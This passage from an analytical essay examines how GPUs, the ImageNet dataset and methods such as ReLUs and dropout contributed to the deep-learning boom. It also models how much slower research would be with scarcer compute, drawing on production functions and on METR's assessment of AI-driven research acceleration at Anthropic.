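| 2.8 billion weights | 1,040 days | 31 days |

The second machine costs about 32 times as much as the first. It trains the smaller model only 13 times as fast, so the gaming cards give more training for the money. It trains the larger model 34 times as fast, which removes that advantage. Even with the smaller model, a researcher could complete only three runs a year on the cheap machine, compared with 45 on the expensive one.

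The newest American figures suggest further concentration. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that companies produced nearly 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2024 and that Epoch AI found none from universities. A survey of computing departments that award doctorates found that, in its latest year, research spending rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million at the 90th percentile but stayed nearly flat at the 10th and 25th percentiles.

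Shared national computers help some of the others. The pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which gives American researchers access to computing, supported about 900 teams of researchers and educators in two and a half years. In September 2026 the government awarded $35 million for a permanent operations centre. Use can still be concentrated when access is free. Between 2014 and 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive universities accounted for 71 per cent of the users of national computing resources and about three-quarters of the computing time.

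### Whether scarcity slows research or improves it

Khandelwal's group argues that the whole field loses when small laboratories can't repeat large experiments. Its example is CLIP, a 2021 model that learns to match images with text. Researchers at first gave much of the credit for CLIP's success to the particular error measure used in training. Controlled experiments later showed that the error measure deserved less credit, but the group estimates that this took three years. The speech researchers had a similar experience with pre-training. In both cases, people knew that a method worked long before they knew which parts of it mattered, and cheaper training runs would have shortened the delay.

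However, Allen and Taufer write that academics have often responded to limited resources with creative ideas that later worked at larger scale. Coates's redesigned network is a good example, since a group with 1,000 machines had less reason to make each one efficient. As another example, Khandelwal's group tested combinations of known techniques for saving time and memory. This cut the time needed to train the billion-weight Pythia model on four A100s from 41 days with standard settings to 18, without changing what the model learns. Scarcity encouraged the group to look for efficient methods, but much of the saving came from software that others had spent years developing.

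Publication records suggest that researchers can still do useful work with little computing power. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found that accepted papers on large general-purpose models used a median of four GPUs, the same number that Khandelwal's typical respondent had. The mean was 46 because a few papers used far more. Papers from institutions with modest computers were sometimes highly cited, although greater computing power was associated with higher output, particularly at companies. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) bases the claim in its title on papers from leading language-processing conferences. These findings don't rule out harm from scarce computing power, because studies of published papers don't include the experiments that people gave up on.

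Efficient methods also help rich laboratories, which can apply the same savings to bigger machines, so a small group's ability to compete depends on how far behind it starts. In 2012 Google's cluster could train a speech network a little over ten times as fast as a single GPU. By the early 2020s, the largest model of its kind from an academically led team had used less than 1 per cent of the compute of the largest company model, even though the team had supercomputers at a national laboratory. A clever student in 2012 could make up much of a tenfold gap with better code and a few more weeks of training, but a hundredfold gap would turn a one-week run into nearly two years.

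## What data and better training methods contributed

AlexNet's designers had two fast graphics cards, 1.2 million labelled photographs and several training methods that LeCun's group had not used in the 1990s. In some accounts of the boom, the data and methods mattered more than the hardware.

### Building ImageNet

Before ImageNet, Fei-Fei Li spent a few months checking pictures for Caltech 101, a collection of about 9,000 images. Understanding AI recounts that her programs did better when she trained them on it, and that other researchers began using it to compare theirs. At Princeton in 2007, she set out to cover every kind of object people commonly see. She took the categories from WordNet, a large database of English words, and kept about 22,000 countable nouns.

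Li's team found the pictures with image search engines. Each query returned at most about a thousand results, so the team added related words to its queries and translated them into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). People then had to check every picture. Li and her student Jia Deng calculated that this would take a team of undergraduates more than 18 years. They instead hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people are paid for small tasks, and finished in about two years.

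Each ImageNet worker saw a set of pictures with a definition and picked out the ones that matched it. Workers agreed more easily about which pictures showed cats than about which showed Burmese cats, so some categories needed more votes than others. At least ten people voted on each picture in a sample from each category, and software used their answers to set how much agreement the remaining pictures needed. When other people checked a sample of the finished categories, 99.7 per cent of the pictures were correctly labelled. By 2014 ImageNet held 14,197,122 pictures.

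The 2012 result didn't depend on the whole collection, so crowdsourcing was less essential than the 18-year estimate makes it look. The contest used about 1.4 million pictures, a tenth of the total, and undergraduates could have checked that many in about two years at the estimated rate. But someone would still have had to want a dataset that large. PASCAL VOC, the contest on which Li's group modelled its own, had fewer than 20,000 pictures in 2010, and a mentor had told Li that she was taking the idea "way too far".

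### Why the first two contests changed little

In 2010 and 2011 the winning programs learned only their last step from the labels. They described small patches of each picture with hand-designed features, combined these descriptions into a long list of numbers, and classified the list with a support vector machine. Hinton notes in *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*, a set of lecture slides, that researchers typically tuned the early stages of such systems by adjusting a few settings. A million labelled pictures could improve the classifier but did little for the features. A neural network learns its features from the same labels, so it could gain more from the extra data.

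| Entry | Top-5 error (%) |
|---|---|
| 2010 winner, NEC and two universities | 28.2 |
| 2011 winner, Xerox Research Centre Europe | 25.8 |
| 2012, best entry without a neural network | 26.2 |
| 2012, AlexNet team, using only the contest's pictures | 16.4 |

The Xerox group had used older methods to cut its error from 33.6 per cent in 2010, but these methods did no better in 2012 than in 2011. The task may have been harder in 2012, because the organisers had replaced 90 categories with breeds of dog. AlexNet's winning error of 15.3 per cent came from an entry that also used pictures from the wider ImageNet collection. More data may have helped even with a training set this large, although that entry also averaged more networks.

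*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) argues that a large dataset alone doesn't drive progress and credits the contest, which scored every program on the same hidden test. The reaction to AlexNet supports this. According to Russakovsky and colleagues, 24 teams entered in 2013, more than in the first three years combined, and the vast majority used deep convolutional networks.

### What a network could have shown without ImageNet

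In 2011 Hinton asked Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher who doubted neural networks, what it would take to convince people like him. Malik suggested PASCAL VOC, but Hinton thought its dataset was too small, so Malik suggested ImageNet.

A rough calculation supports Hinton's objection. AlexNet had about 60 million weights, or 50 per training picture in the ImageNet contest. Trained on PASCAL's pictures, it would have had about 3,000 weights per picture and could easily have memorised the whole set. DanNet, a network trained on GPUs, had already won contests with small datasets, but few vision researchers had changed their minds.

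Pictures without reliable labels were plentiful. The Tiny Images collection had 80 million, each labelled with the search term used to find it, and many of the labels were wrong. In *How to learn an object recognition system with millions of parameters*, a talk that used this collection, Hinton argued that a competitive vision system would need so many weights that it would have to learn its features from unlabelled pictures. AlexNet could be trained on labelled pictures alone because Li's team had by then produced enough of them.

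Deep learning also made progress in speech recognition. The Toronto network beat existing methods on TIMIT, a set of recordings of 630 people reading ten sentences each, and Microsoft, IBM and Google adopted the approach independently of ImageNet. Hsu writes that success with images mattered because it suggested deep learning might be a general-purpose method. Without ImageNet, deep learning would probably still have spread through speech recognition, but vision researchers would have had much less reason to switch.

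### Rectified units and starting weights

Hinton said that small datasets, slow computers, badly chosen starting weights and the wrong activation function had held backpropagation back. Researchers could fix the last two with almost no extra resources once they knew how.

The better activation function was the ReLU, which had made training six times as fast in Krizhevsky's small test. Its slope is 1 for any positive input, so backpropagation passes the error signal through an active unit at full strength, while the S-shaped curve of 1986 passes on at most a quarter of the signal. But a ReLU whose input is negative for every example has a slope of zero and never learns. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, avoided this by trying different sizes of initial weights until the network learned, which usually took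 only a few attempts. They also gave each hidden unit a starting constant of 1 to push its input above zero.

A formula can replace this trial and error. Suppose a unit has n inputs whose mean square is s, and the computer draws each starting weight at random with variance v. The weighted sum then has variance nvs. A ReLU sets the negative half of these sums to zero, so the mean square of its output is nvs/2. The signal keeps its strength from layer to layer if nv/2 = 1, which gives

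v = 2/n.

*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) tests this rule against an older one, Xavier initialisation, which does not account for the halving and sets v = 1/n. Under the older rule, each ReLU layer weakens the signal by a factor of √2. The signal therefore shrinks by a factor of 16 over AlexNet's eight layers, about 2,000 over 22 layers, and about 33,000 over 30 layers.

On ImageNet, a 22-layer network learned with either the older or the new rule for setting initial weights. On another network, the final top-5 errors were almost the same, at 13.44 per cent with the older rule and 13.34 per cent with the new one. A 30-layer network learned only with the new rule, but the researchers saw no benefit from the extra depth. At AlexNet's depth, a few rough attempts at setting the weights were good enough. The exact formula became important only when researchers could afford to train much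 deeper networks.

### Dropout

Dropout switches off a random half of a layer's units for each training example, so a unit can't rely on particular other units and has to learn something useful in many combinations. A layer of H units has 2^H possible combinations, so training resembles fitting a vast number of networks that share their weights. After training, the network uses all the units with their outgoing weights halved, which roughly averages the answers of all those networks.

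Hinton's group measured the effect on several tasks.

| Task | Error without dropout (%) | Error with dropout (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, standard network | 1.6 (best published) | 1.3 |
| TIMIT speech sounds | 22.7 | 19.7 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 16.6 | 15.6 |
| ImageNet 2010, first choice only | 48.6 | 42.4 |

The ImageNet result is the most important because dropout put a deep network ahead of the best earlier method, which used hand-designed features and had an error of 45.7 per cent. Without dropout, the network did worse than that method, even though it was trained on a GPU with a million labelled pictures. Part of the gain came from the network's size, because the version with dropout had two extra layers of 4,096 units. The researchers left these layers out of the version without dropout because they made its results worse.

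Dropout lengthened ImageNet training on one GTX 580 from two days to four. Hinton and colleagues chose their designs by comparing "a large number of different architectures" on held-out data, which would have been very slow on a CPU. Even the digit experiments were large by 1990s standards. One network had two hidden layers of 1,200 units and trained for 3,000 passes over the data. That took about 2.6 × 10^15 FLOP, or 1,000 times the total for LeNet-5. The processor that trained LeNet-5 would have needed six to eight years to train this network.

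### Running a 1989 network again

Experiments that needed much less computing could have revealed some of these benefits. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a digit-reading network that LeCun's group had described in 1989. It had 9,760 weights and learned from 7,291 digits, each 16 pixels square. The original training took three days on a Sun workstation. Karpathy's laptop finished in 90 seconds, about 3,000 times as fast, without using its graphics processor. A modern data-centre GPU was slower than the laptop, probably because the network was so small and trained on one digit at a time.

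By the usual rule, the training run took about 64 billion FLOP, so the Sun computer averaged 250,000 FLOP/s. AlexNet's graphics cards averaged 1.4 trillion FLOP/s, which is 5.6 million times as fast. Hinton's claim that computers had been millions of times too slow is therefore about right, if AlexNet is the standard.

The original digits were probably lost, so Karpathy shrank digits from MNIST to the same size. His copy of the network misclassified 82 of 2,007 test digits, compared with 102 for the original network. He then added modern methods one after another.

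| Version, each including the changes above it | Passes over the data | Digits misread |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the 1989 network | 23 | 82 |
| Error measure designed for choosing between categories | 23 | 87 |
| AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight | 23 | 72 |
| Training digits shifted by up to one pixel | 60 | 43 |
| Dropout and ReLUs | 80 | 32 |

The new error measure let the network fit every training digit perfectly but did not improve its results on new digits. Shifting the training digits helped most because it made them harder to memorise. Karpathy also tried ReLUs alone in the original network and found no substantial gain. This is consistent with the theory, since a network with only four layers loses little of its error signal as it passes backward. Differences of about ten digits could be due to chance, especially because Karpathy tried every version on the same test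 digits.

In a separate test, Karpathy enlarged the training set to 50,000 digits.

| | 7,291 training digits | 50,000 training digits |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 methods | 82 misread | 54 misread |
| Modern methods | 32 misread | 24 misread |

Modern methods cut the errors by more than half with either training set, while the extra digits cut them by a quarter to a third. Karpathy did not test a larger version of the network, but he expected that further significant gains would need one, which would take more compute and more work to keep training stable. A transformer, a newer kind of network, did worse than the convolutional network at about the same size.

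Karpathy's exercise separates the effect of methods from the effect of hardware unusually well. All the modern methods together would have lengthened the 1989 run from three days to almost twelve, so LeCun's group could have used them on its Sun workstation. More data would have been harder to use, because training the old design on the larger set for 100 passes, as Karpathy did, would have taken about three months on that machine.

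But Karpathy knew which methods to try. Researchers had spent 33 years finding them, often with experiments on much faster machines, and he could test each idea in minutes. The five versions in the first table would have taken about a month in 1989, and someone without his knowledge would have spent many more months on ideas that failed. Such a small task also cannot show how methods affect large networks. Karpathy noted that several later inventions, such as shortcuts that carry signals past some of a network's layers, matter only in much larger models.

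### The falling cost of AlexNet's accuracy

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured progress in methods on a larger task by counting the FLOP that each of several networks from after 2012 needed to match AlexNet's top-5 accuracy of 79.1 per cent on ImageNet. By 2019 this number had fallen 44-fold. A new method's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to match an old one. The gain can come from fewer passes over the data, less arithmetic in each pass, or both.

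| Network | Reduction in passes | Reduction in FLOP per pass | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 11 | 0.38 (more work per pass) | 4.3 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

Between 2012 and 2019, GPU FLOP/s per dollar rose only about sevenfold, according to Epoch AI's average trend. If a CPU needed a little over a month to train AlexNet, it could have reached the same accuracy in about a day with 2019 methods, provided those methods used the processor as fully. Someone who knew them in 2012 would therefore not have needed a graphics card to match AlexNet's accuracy.

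The 44-fold figure is sensitive to small choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and measuring from that point reduces the gain to 30-fold. Lowering the learning rate smoothly instead of in steps often made the later networks look two to four times as efficient. The researchers did little to tune the later networks for this target, so the true gain could be larger.

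The measurement leaves out the compute that researchers spent on finding the methods. EfficientNet, for example, came partly from architecture search, in which a computer tests many designs automatically. The measurement also starts in 2012, so it can't show how much methods contributed to AlexNet itself. Hernandez and Brown think AlexNet was a large gain over earlier systems, because scaling those up to the same accuracy would have taken far more compute, but they did not try to measure the gain. For the years before 2012, the dropout comparison is better evidence that methods mattered.

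### Why the credit doesn't divide into percentages

Several experiments from the period had some of AlexNet's advantages but not all of them.

| Case | Cheap GPUs | Large labelled image set | Deep network with newer methods | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DanNet, 2011 | yes | no | partly | won four smaller contests |
| University of Amsterdam, 2011 | yes | yes | no | 42.5% error at locating objects |
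| Toronto network without dropout, 2012 | yes | yes | partly | lost to the best older method |
| Google's 16,000-core network | no | yes | partly | 70% more accurate than the previous best on 22,000 categories |
| AlexNet, 2012 | yes | yes | yes | won by a wide margin |

The Amsterdam team trained a support vector machine on a GPU and won the 2011 contest for locating objects in ImageNet pictures. A year later, AlexNet's team cut the error on that task to 34.2 per cent. The Amsterdam team also had a GPU and the ImageNet data, so its weaker result must have had more to do with its methods. Google's experiment is the only case without GPUs, and its cluster provided the computing power at a much higher price.

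Inputs are complements when each is more useful if the others are plentiful. In the extreme case, a result needs all of them. If AlexNet's victory needed GPUs, ImageNet and dropout, removing any one would have prevented it. Each would be responsible for 100 per cent of the victory, for a total of 300 per cent. Crediting only dropout because it arrived last doesn't solve the problem, since Hinton's group could hardly have tested it on ImageNet without the other two.

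Some inputs can also partly replace one another, as deformed copies of digits replace new ones. The share of the improvement credited to each input then depends on the order in which they are added. In Karpathy's experiment, modern methods and extra data together reduced the errors from 82 to 24, a fall of 58. The extra data accounts for 28 of those 58 (48 per cent) if added first, but only 8 (14 per cent) if added after the modern methods.

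Percentages make more sense when the effects multiply. Hernandez and Brown estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs rose 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, while methods became 25 times as efficient, which together is equivalent to 7.5 million times as much compute. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for about 80 per cent of the increase and methods for 20 per cent. But much of the growth in compute came from spending more money and using more chips at once, not from cheaper hardware. The calculation also assumes that methods save as much compute on the largest projects as on AlexNet's task, and Hernandez and Brown suspect that the savings on the largest projects are considerably greater.

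## How much slower research would have been with dearer compute

Even if nobody can divide the credit for the boom, one can estimate how long researchers would have waited without cheap graphics cards. One way is to work out when ordinary processors would have caught up with the cards. Another is to treat research as a process that turns people's work and compute into progress, and estimate how much progress slows when compute becomes scarce.

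### Waiting for ordinary processors

Suppose a GPU gives G times the speed of an ordinary processor for the same money, and the processor's price-performance rises R-fold every ten years. The processor reaches the GPU's original level after

delay = 10 × log G / log R years.

Cireşan and colleagues reported a 40-fold speedup from their graphics card in 2010, and put the growth of computing power per euro at 100- to 1,000-fold a decade. A 40-fold improvement would take 10 × log₁₀(40) / 2 = 8.0 years at the slower rate and 10 × log₁₀(40) / 3 = 5.3 years at the faster one. On those figures, someone with an ordinary processor could have first matched the speed of their experiments sometime between 2015 and 2018.

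Both the growth rates and the 40-fold speedup are doubtful inputs. The growth rates seem to describe computing in general, including graphics cards, so they are probably too high for a world without the cards. The same paper reports that processor cores had become at least 20 times as fast in the roughly 12 years since researchers first tried neural networks on the MNIST digits. At 20-fold every 12 years, another 40-fold gain would take almost 15 years. But the 40-fold figure also depends on the group's own CPU program, and the hardware alone was perhaps three to five times as fast.

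| GPU's advantage | Delay at 1,000-fold a decade | Delay at 100-fold | Delay at 20-fold, the long-run CPU trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40-fold | 5.3 years | 8.0 years | 12.3 years |
| 5-fold | 2.3 years | 3.5 years | 5.4 years |
| 3-fold | 1.6 years | 2.4 years | 3.7 years |

The most realistic assumptions are a three- to fivefold advantage and the long-run CPU trend, which together give a delay of about four to five years. For a group that could not write fast CPU programs, the delay would have been closer to the 12 years in the top row.

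### Stalled cores and possible substitutes

The formula assumes that processors kept improving in ways neural networks could use. By 2010 manufacturers were mostly adding cores to their chips instead of making each core faster. More cores help only if the program can divide its work among them. The IDSIA group changed the weights after every image, so each step had to wait for the previous one. The group wrote that using several cores was "not easy either".

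The group's computer had a four-core processor, and each core could process four numbers at once. If the group's CPU program used neither feature, perfect use of both would have made it 16 times as fast and cut the graphics card's speed advantage from 40-fold to 2.5-fold. A real program would have gained less, partly because the training images took up almost 50 megabytes, too much for the processor's fast memory. Updating the weights after a batch of images, as Raina's group did, would have made the work easier to divide. Without GPUs, researchers would have had a strong reason to make this change instead of waiting for faster cores.

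Clusters were another possible substitute. They were inefficient at training one large network but much better suited to searching among small designs, because 40 desktop computers can train 40 different networks without exchanging data.

Pinto's group had already used game consoles instead of expensive computers in its search. Consoles would still have been available if Nvidia had never released CUDA, but not if there had been no mass market for games. That market made both consoles and graphics cards cheap, and dedicated chips had no equivalent.

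### Starting early on a slow machine

A researcher can run an experiment on slow processors instead of waiting for faster ones. Training the best IDSIA network would have taken about 190 days with the group's CPU program, so a run started in 2010 could have finished by 2011. Slow hardware is a much bigger problem for a project that needs many runs.

Consider a project that takes one year on a GPU. A laboratory without GPUs starts at 1/G of that speed but regularly replaces its computers, whose speed grows at a continuous rate g. After T years, it has done as much work as its first computers would have done in (e^(gT) − 1)/g years. It needs G years' worth, so it finishes when

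T = ln(1 + gG) / g.

With g = 0.30, the long-run CPU trend, the project takes 8.6 years at a 40-fold disadvantage, 3.1 years at a fivefold one, and 2.1 years at a threefold one. A doctoral student could complete a project of two or three years, but hardly anyone would spend more than eight years on a method that most of the field had rejected.

### Combining people and compute

These calculations assume that the slower laboratory does the same experiments in the same order, but people with less compute choose their experiments more carefully. Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function, a formula for how much output a given set of inputs produces.

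Let L be researchers' labour, C research compute and F the pace of research, each measured relative to a starting level of 1. The Cobb-Douglas function multiplies the inputs:

F = L^a × C^(1−a).

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, taken from Ryan Greenblatt's model in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. With these exponents, if labour stays the same and compute falls to a tenth, research runs at 0.1^0.45 = 0.355 of its original speed, which is 2.8 times slower.

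The Cobb-Douglas form fixes the elasticity of substitution, σ, at 1. This number measures how easily one input can replace the other. The constant-elasticity form lets it take other values:

F = (0.55 L^ρ + 0.45 C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

With an elasticity of 0.5, people and compute are poor substitutes for each other and ρ is −1. A tenth of the compute gives F = 1 / (0.55 + 0.45/0.1) = 1/5.05, so research is about 5 times slower. With an elasticity of 2, ρ is 0.5 and F = (0.55 + 0.45 × √0.1)² = 0.48, so research is about 2 times slower. The same calculation gives the other rows of this table.

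| Compute available | Times slower, σ = 0.5 | Times slower, σ = 1 | Times slower, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| One fifth | 2.8 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| One tenth | 5.1 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| One fortieth | 18.6 | 5.3 | 2.6 |

If GPUs were only three to five times as fast as ordinary processors, research without them would have been about 1.5 to 3 times slower at any of these elasticities. The choice of elasticity matters much more if GPUs were 40 times as fast.

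### Limits of the formulas

The exponents are guesses. Choosing 0.45 for compute assumes that a tenfold cut in compute makes research 2.8 times slower, so the formula isn't independent evidence for that figure. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives labour a weight of 0.7, based on labour's share of American research spending, which implies that research would be 2.0 times slower. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives labour and compute similar importance, and equal exponents imply that research would be 3.2 times slower.

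The formulas produce strange results at the extremes. With an elasticity of 2 and no compute, research would continue at 30 per cent of its normal pace, which is impossible in a field that learns by training networks. With an elasticity below 1, unlimited labour can raise the pace only to a fixed ceiling. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an article from the research organisation Forethought, puts this ceiling at about 2 to about 100 times the current pace, using equal weights for labour and compute and economists' usual range of estimates for ρ. With those weights, the same ceiling applies to unlimited compute with a fixed number of researchers.

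The estimate also depends on whether the weights describe research with GPUs or before them. If they describe research with GPUs and the elasticity is 0.5, cutting compute 40-fold makes research 18.6 times slower. If the same weights describe research before GPUs, raising compute 40-fold makes it only 1.8 times faster, because the shortage of researchers soon becomes the main limit. Anyone who applies modern weights to 2009 has to decide which situation they describe. Only the Cobb-Douglas form gives the same factor, 5.3, in both directions.

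A slower pace also has to be converted into years. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses the equation

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ,

where A is the quality of algorithms, E is the compute spent on experiments, β reflects how quickly ideas become harder to find, and λ how strongly progress responds to compute. If E grows at a steady rate, cutting it G-fold eventually puts progress behind by the time E takes to grow G-fold. That is the same delay as in the calculation for ordinary processors, because this model assumes that compute is the only input that matters.

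Growth in the number of researchers shortens the delay. Suppose the number doubles every five years, a continuous rate of 0.14 per year, while compute follows the CPU trend. With Greenblatt's exponents, a 40-fold cut in compute then delays research by 0.45 × ln 40 / (0.55 × 0.14 + 0.45 × 0.30) = 7.9 years instead of 12.3.

### Estimates from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how companies responded to prices. If w is the wage and r the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will choose its inputs so that

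log(C/L) = σ log(w/r) + a constant.

If wages double relative to the price of compute, a company with an elasticity of 2 will use four times as much compute per employee. With an elasticity of 0.5, it will use only 1.4 times as much.

Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and compute per employee rose by an even larger factor. Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution between compute and labor of 2.58, which means companies could easily replace people with compute. With that elasticity and Greenblatt's weights, a tenfold cut in compute would make research 2.0 times slower.

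They also measured research compute by the number of experiments it was enough for at close to the size of the largest models. Because those models grew so quickly, the cost of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even though each FLOP became cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that they could not replace it with people. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, a tenfold cut in the number of experiments makes research ten times slower.

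Poor data make it hard to choose between these results. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always spent a third as much on it as on training, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, although companies are supposed to choose this number as one of their inputs. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why this version accounts for 98 per cent of the variation in the data.

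A wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio never changed, but companies may have changed it a great deal. After the Chinese AI companies MiniMax and Z.ai went public, Denain and Wu wrote for Epoch AI that the final training run is the last step in a long and expensive process of exploration.

The estimate of 2.58 is also fragile. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, it fell to 0.89, at which a tenfold cut in compute makes research about 3 times slower. An elasticity below 1 means that people and compute are complements, the opposite of their main finding, though they describe the results as qualitatively similar. The analysis has 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and many of the wages are estimates from job advertisements and similar sources.

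### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A more direct approach is to observe what happens when one input suddenly increases. AI systems now do part of the research at the companies that build them, which adds to the supply of labour. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI had sped up research at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

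Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They measured progress with a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

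Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calculated how much more research labour it would take to double the overall pace of progress. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and compute have equal exponents and researchers get no extra compute for experiments, labour must rise by the square of that factor, or about four to nine times.

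Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis would be the most useful part for judging how far compute limits research. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies, and it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method.

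Training models to reason at length may also explain the acceleration. nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments begun in 2024, that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced models trained this way. AI agents were too weak at the time to explain that change. Anthropic's progress did not speed up until late 2025, so it may have benefited from the same method later. METR agrees that causes other than AI assistance probably contributed in late 2025, but its reasons for thinking that AI explains most of the speed-up now are redacted.

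### Tadepalli's reply

Tadepalli argues that METR credited AI with gains that came from additional research compute. Suppose AI makes researchers K times as productive. They have more ideas to test, so in Greenblatt's model each extra unit of compute becomes K^0.55 times as valuable. That value falls as the company adds compute, returning to its old level once compute has also grown K-fold. A company that can buy compute at a constant price should therefore increase its compute K-fold too.

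Progress then speeds up by K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K. On a logarithmic scale, 55 per cent of the gain comes from AI's labour and 45 per cent from compute. If METR's 80 per cent is split in the same proportions, AI's labour accounts for 44 per cent of the total acceleration, research compute for 36 per cent, and other causes for the rest. If compute rises as fast as labour, Cotra's calculation requires both to grow by a factor of only two to three, instead of requiring labour to grow by a factor of four to nine.

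METR's statement about training compute doesn't refute this argument, because a company can spend more on experiments without making its final training runs larger. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, repeats an Anthropic researcher's comment that they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". Another researcher described trying ten ideas at once to see which worked. These remarks suggest easier coding increased the demand for experiments.

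Tadepalli infers the extra compute from what a sensible company would do, without figures for what Anthropic did. The result depends on the price of compute staying constant. Barlark reports Tadepalli's estimate that AI's share could reach 80 per cent if each doubling of research compute made the next unit about 2.5 times as expensive. The formula supports this estimate, since the company would then expand compute by only K^0.29 and AI would provide 81 per cent of the joint gain. Tadepalli thinks such a steep rise is unlikely. The argument also assumes that Anthropic was willing to increase its research budget. With a fixed budget and a fixed staff, it could not have bought any more compute at the same price.

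Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's total compute spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That total includes the cost of serving customers, and it was already growing quickly before progress sped up. Research compute could explain the speedup only if it grew faster after October 2025 than before. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety research, but the company dropped that check partway through.

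Estimates of researchers' productivity don't settle the question either, because they differ so much that they are consistent with a large increase in research compute or with none. Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's report that contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and infers that coding agents had made researchers more than twice as productive. Cotra cites staff who put the gain at about 12-fold.

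Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a cause. If labour and compute both double, research goes twice as fast. Doubling only labour would make it 1.46 times as fast, and doubling only compute 1.37 times. If Anthropic bought more compute only because AI had made researchers faster, METR can reasonably say that AI caused the whole gain. But a government that limited research compute could still prevent much of that gain.

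### Small groups and untried ideas

The companies in these studies could hire people or buy compute as prices changed. A doctoral student in 2009 could do little of either, so the companies' elasticity is a poor guide to how the student would have coped. The student could mainly make up for limited compute by thinking of more efficient methods. Bergstra and Bengio's random searches needed only about a twelfth as many trials as grid searches to match their results, and better CPU programs could recover much of the speed of a GPU. Such savings could make up for a three- to fivefold disadvantage, but probably not for a 40-fold one.

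The early researchers also benefited because hardly anyone had tried the most useful ideas on large networks. Whitfill and Wu multiply the pace of research by A^φ, where φ is below 1 if ideas become harder to find as algorithms improve. A company today may need many experiments to detect an improvement of a few per cent. Krizhevsky could still find gains as large as the ReLU's, so with fewer trials he would have missed small refinements before he missed gains of that size.

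The smooth formulas fit the final step less well because a laboratory either wins a contest or doesn't. With a third to a fifth of the compute, AlexNet's five-and-a-half-day run would have taken about 17 to 28 days, leaving time for 13 to 22 runs a year on one machine. That is enough to train the winning entry's seven networks, but it leaves little room for failed attempts. With a fortieth of the compute, a single run would have taken about seven months.

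Whitfill and Wu's count of near-frontier experiments is especially misleading here. If compute had been ten times as expensive for everyone, the largest networks and the experiments might both have shrunk tenfold, leaving the number of near-frontier experiments unchanged. Their formula would then predict no slowdown in algorithmic progress, even though no number of small networks would have changed vision researchers' minds as AlexNet did.

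The supply of researchers was not fixed either, since many joined only after AlexNet won. In the extreme case where the number of researchers rises and falls in proportion to the pace of progress, L = F, and the Cobb-Douglas formula becomes F = F^0.55 × C^0.45, which simplifies to F = C. A tenfold cut in compute then makes research ten times slower instead of 2.8 times, because slow progress also keeps people away.

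Expensive compute would have held back university groups for several years, but the field as a whole would probably have had a convincing result sooner, from a company with its own data centres. Google could already train very large networks on ordinary processors.

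## Which later innovations fit within a compute cap

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed innovations that mattered for recent language models, found out how much compute researchers used to develop each one, and counted how many would have fitted under a limit. This approach does not model the pace of research.

### What each innovation used

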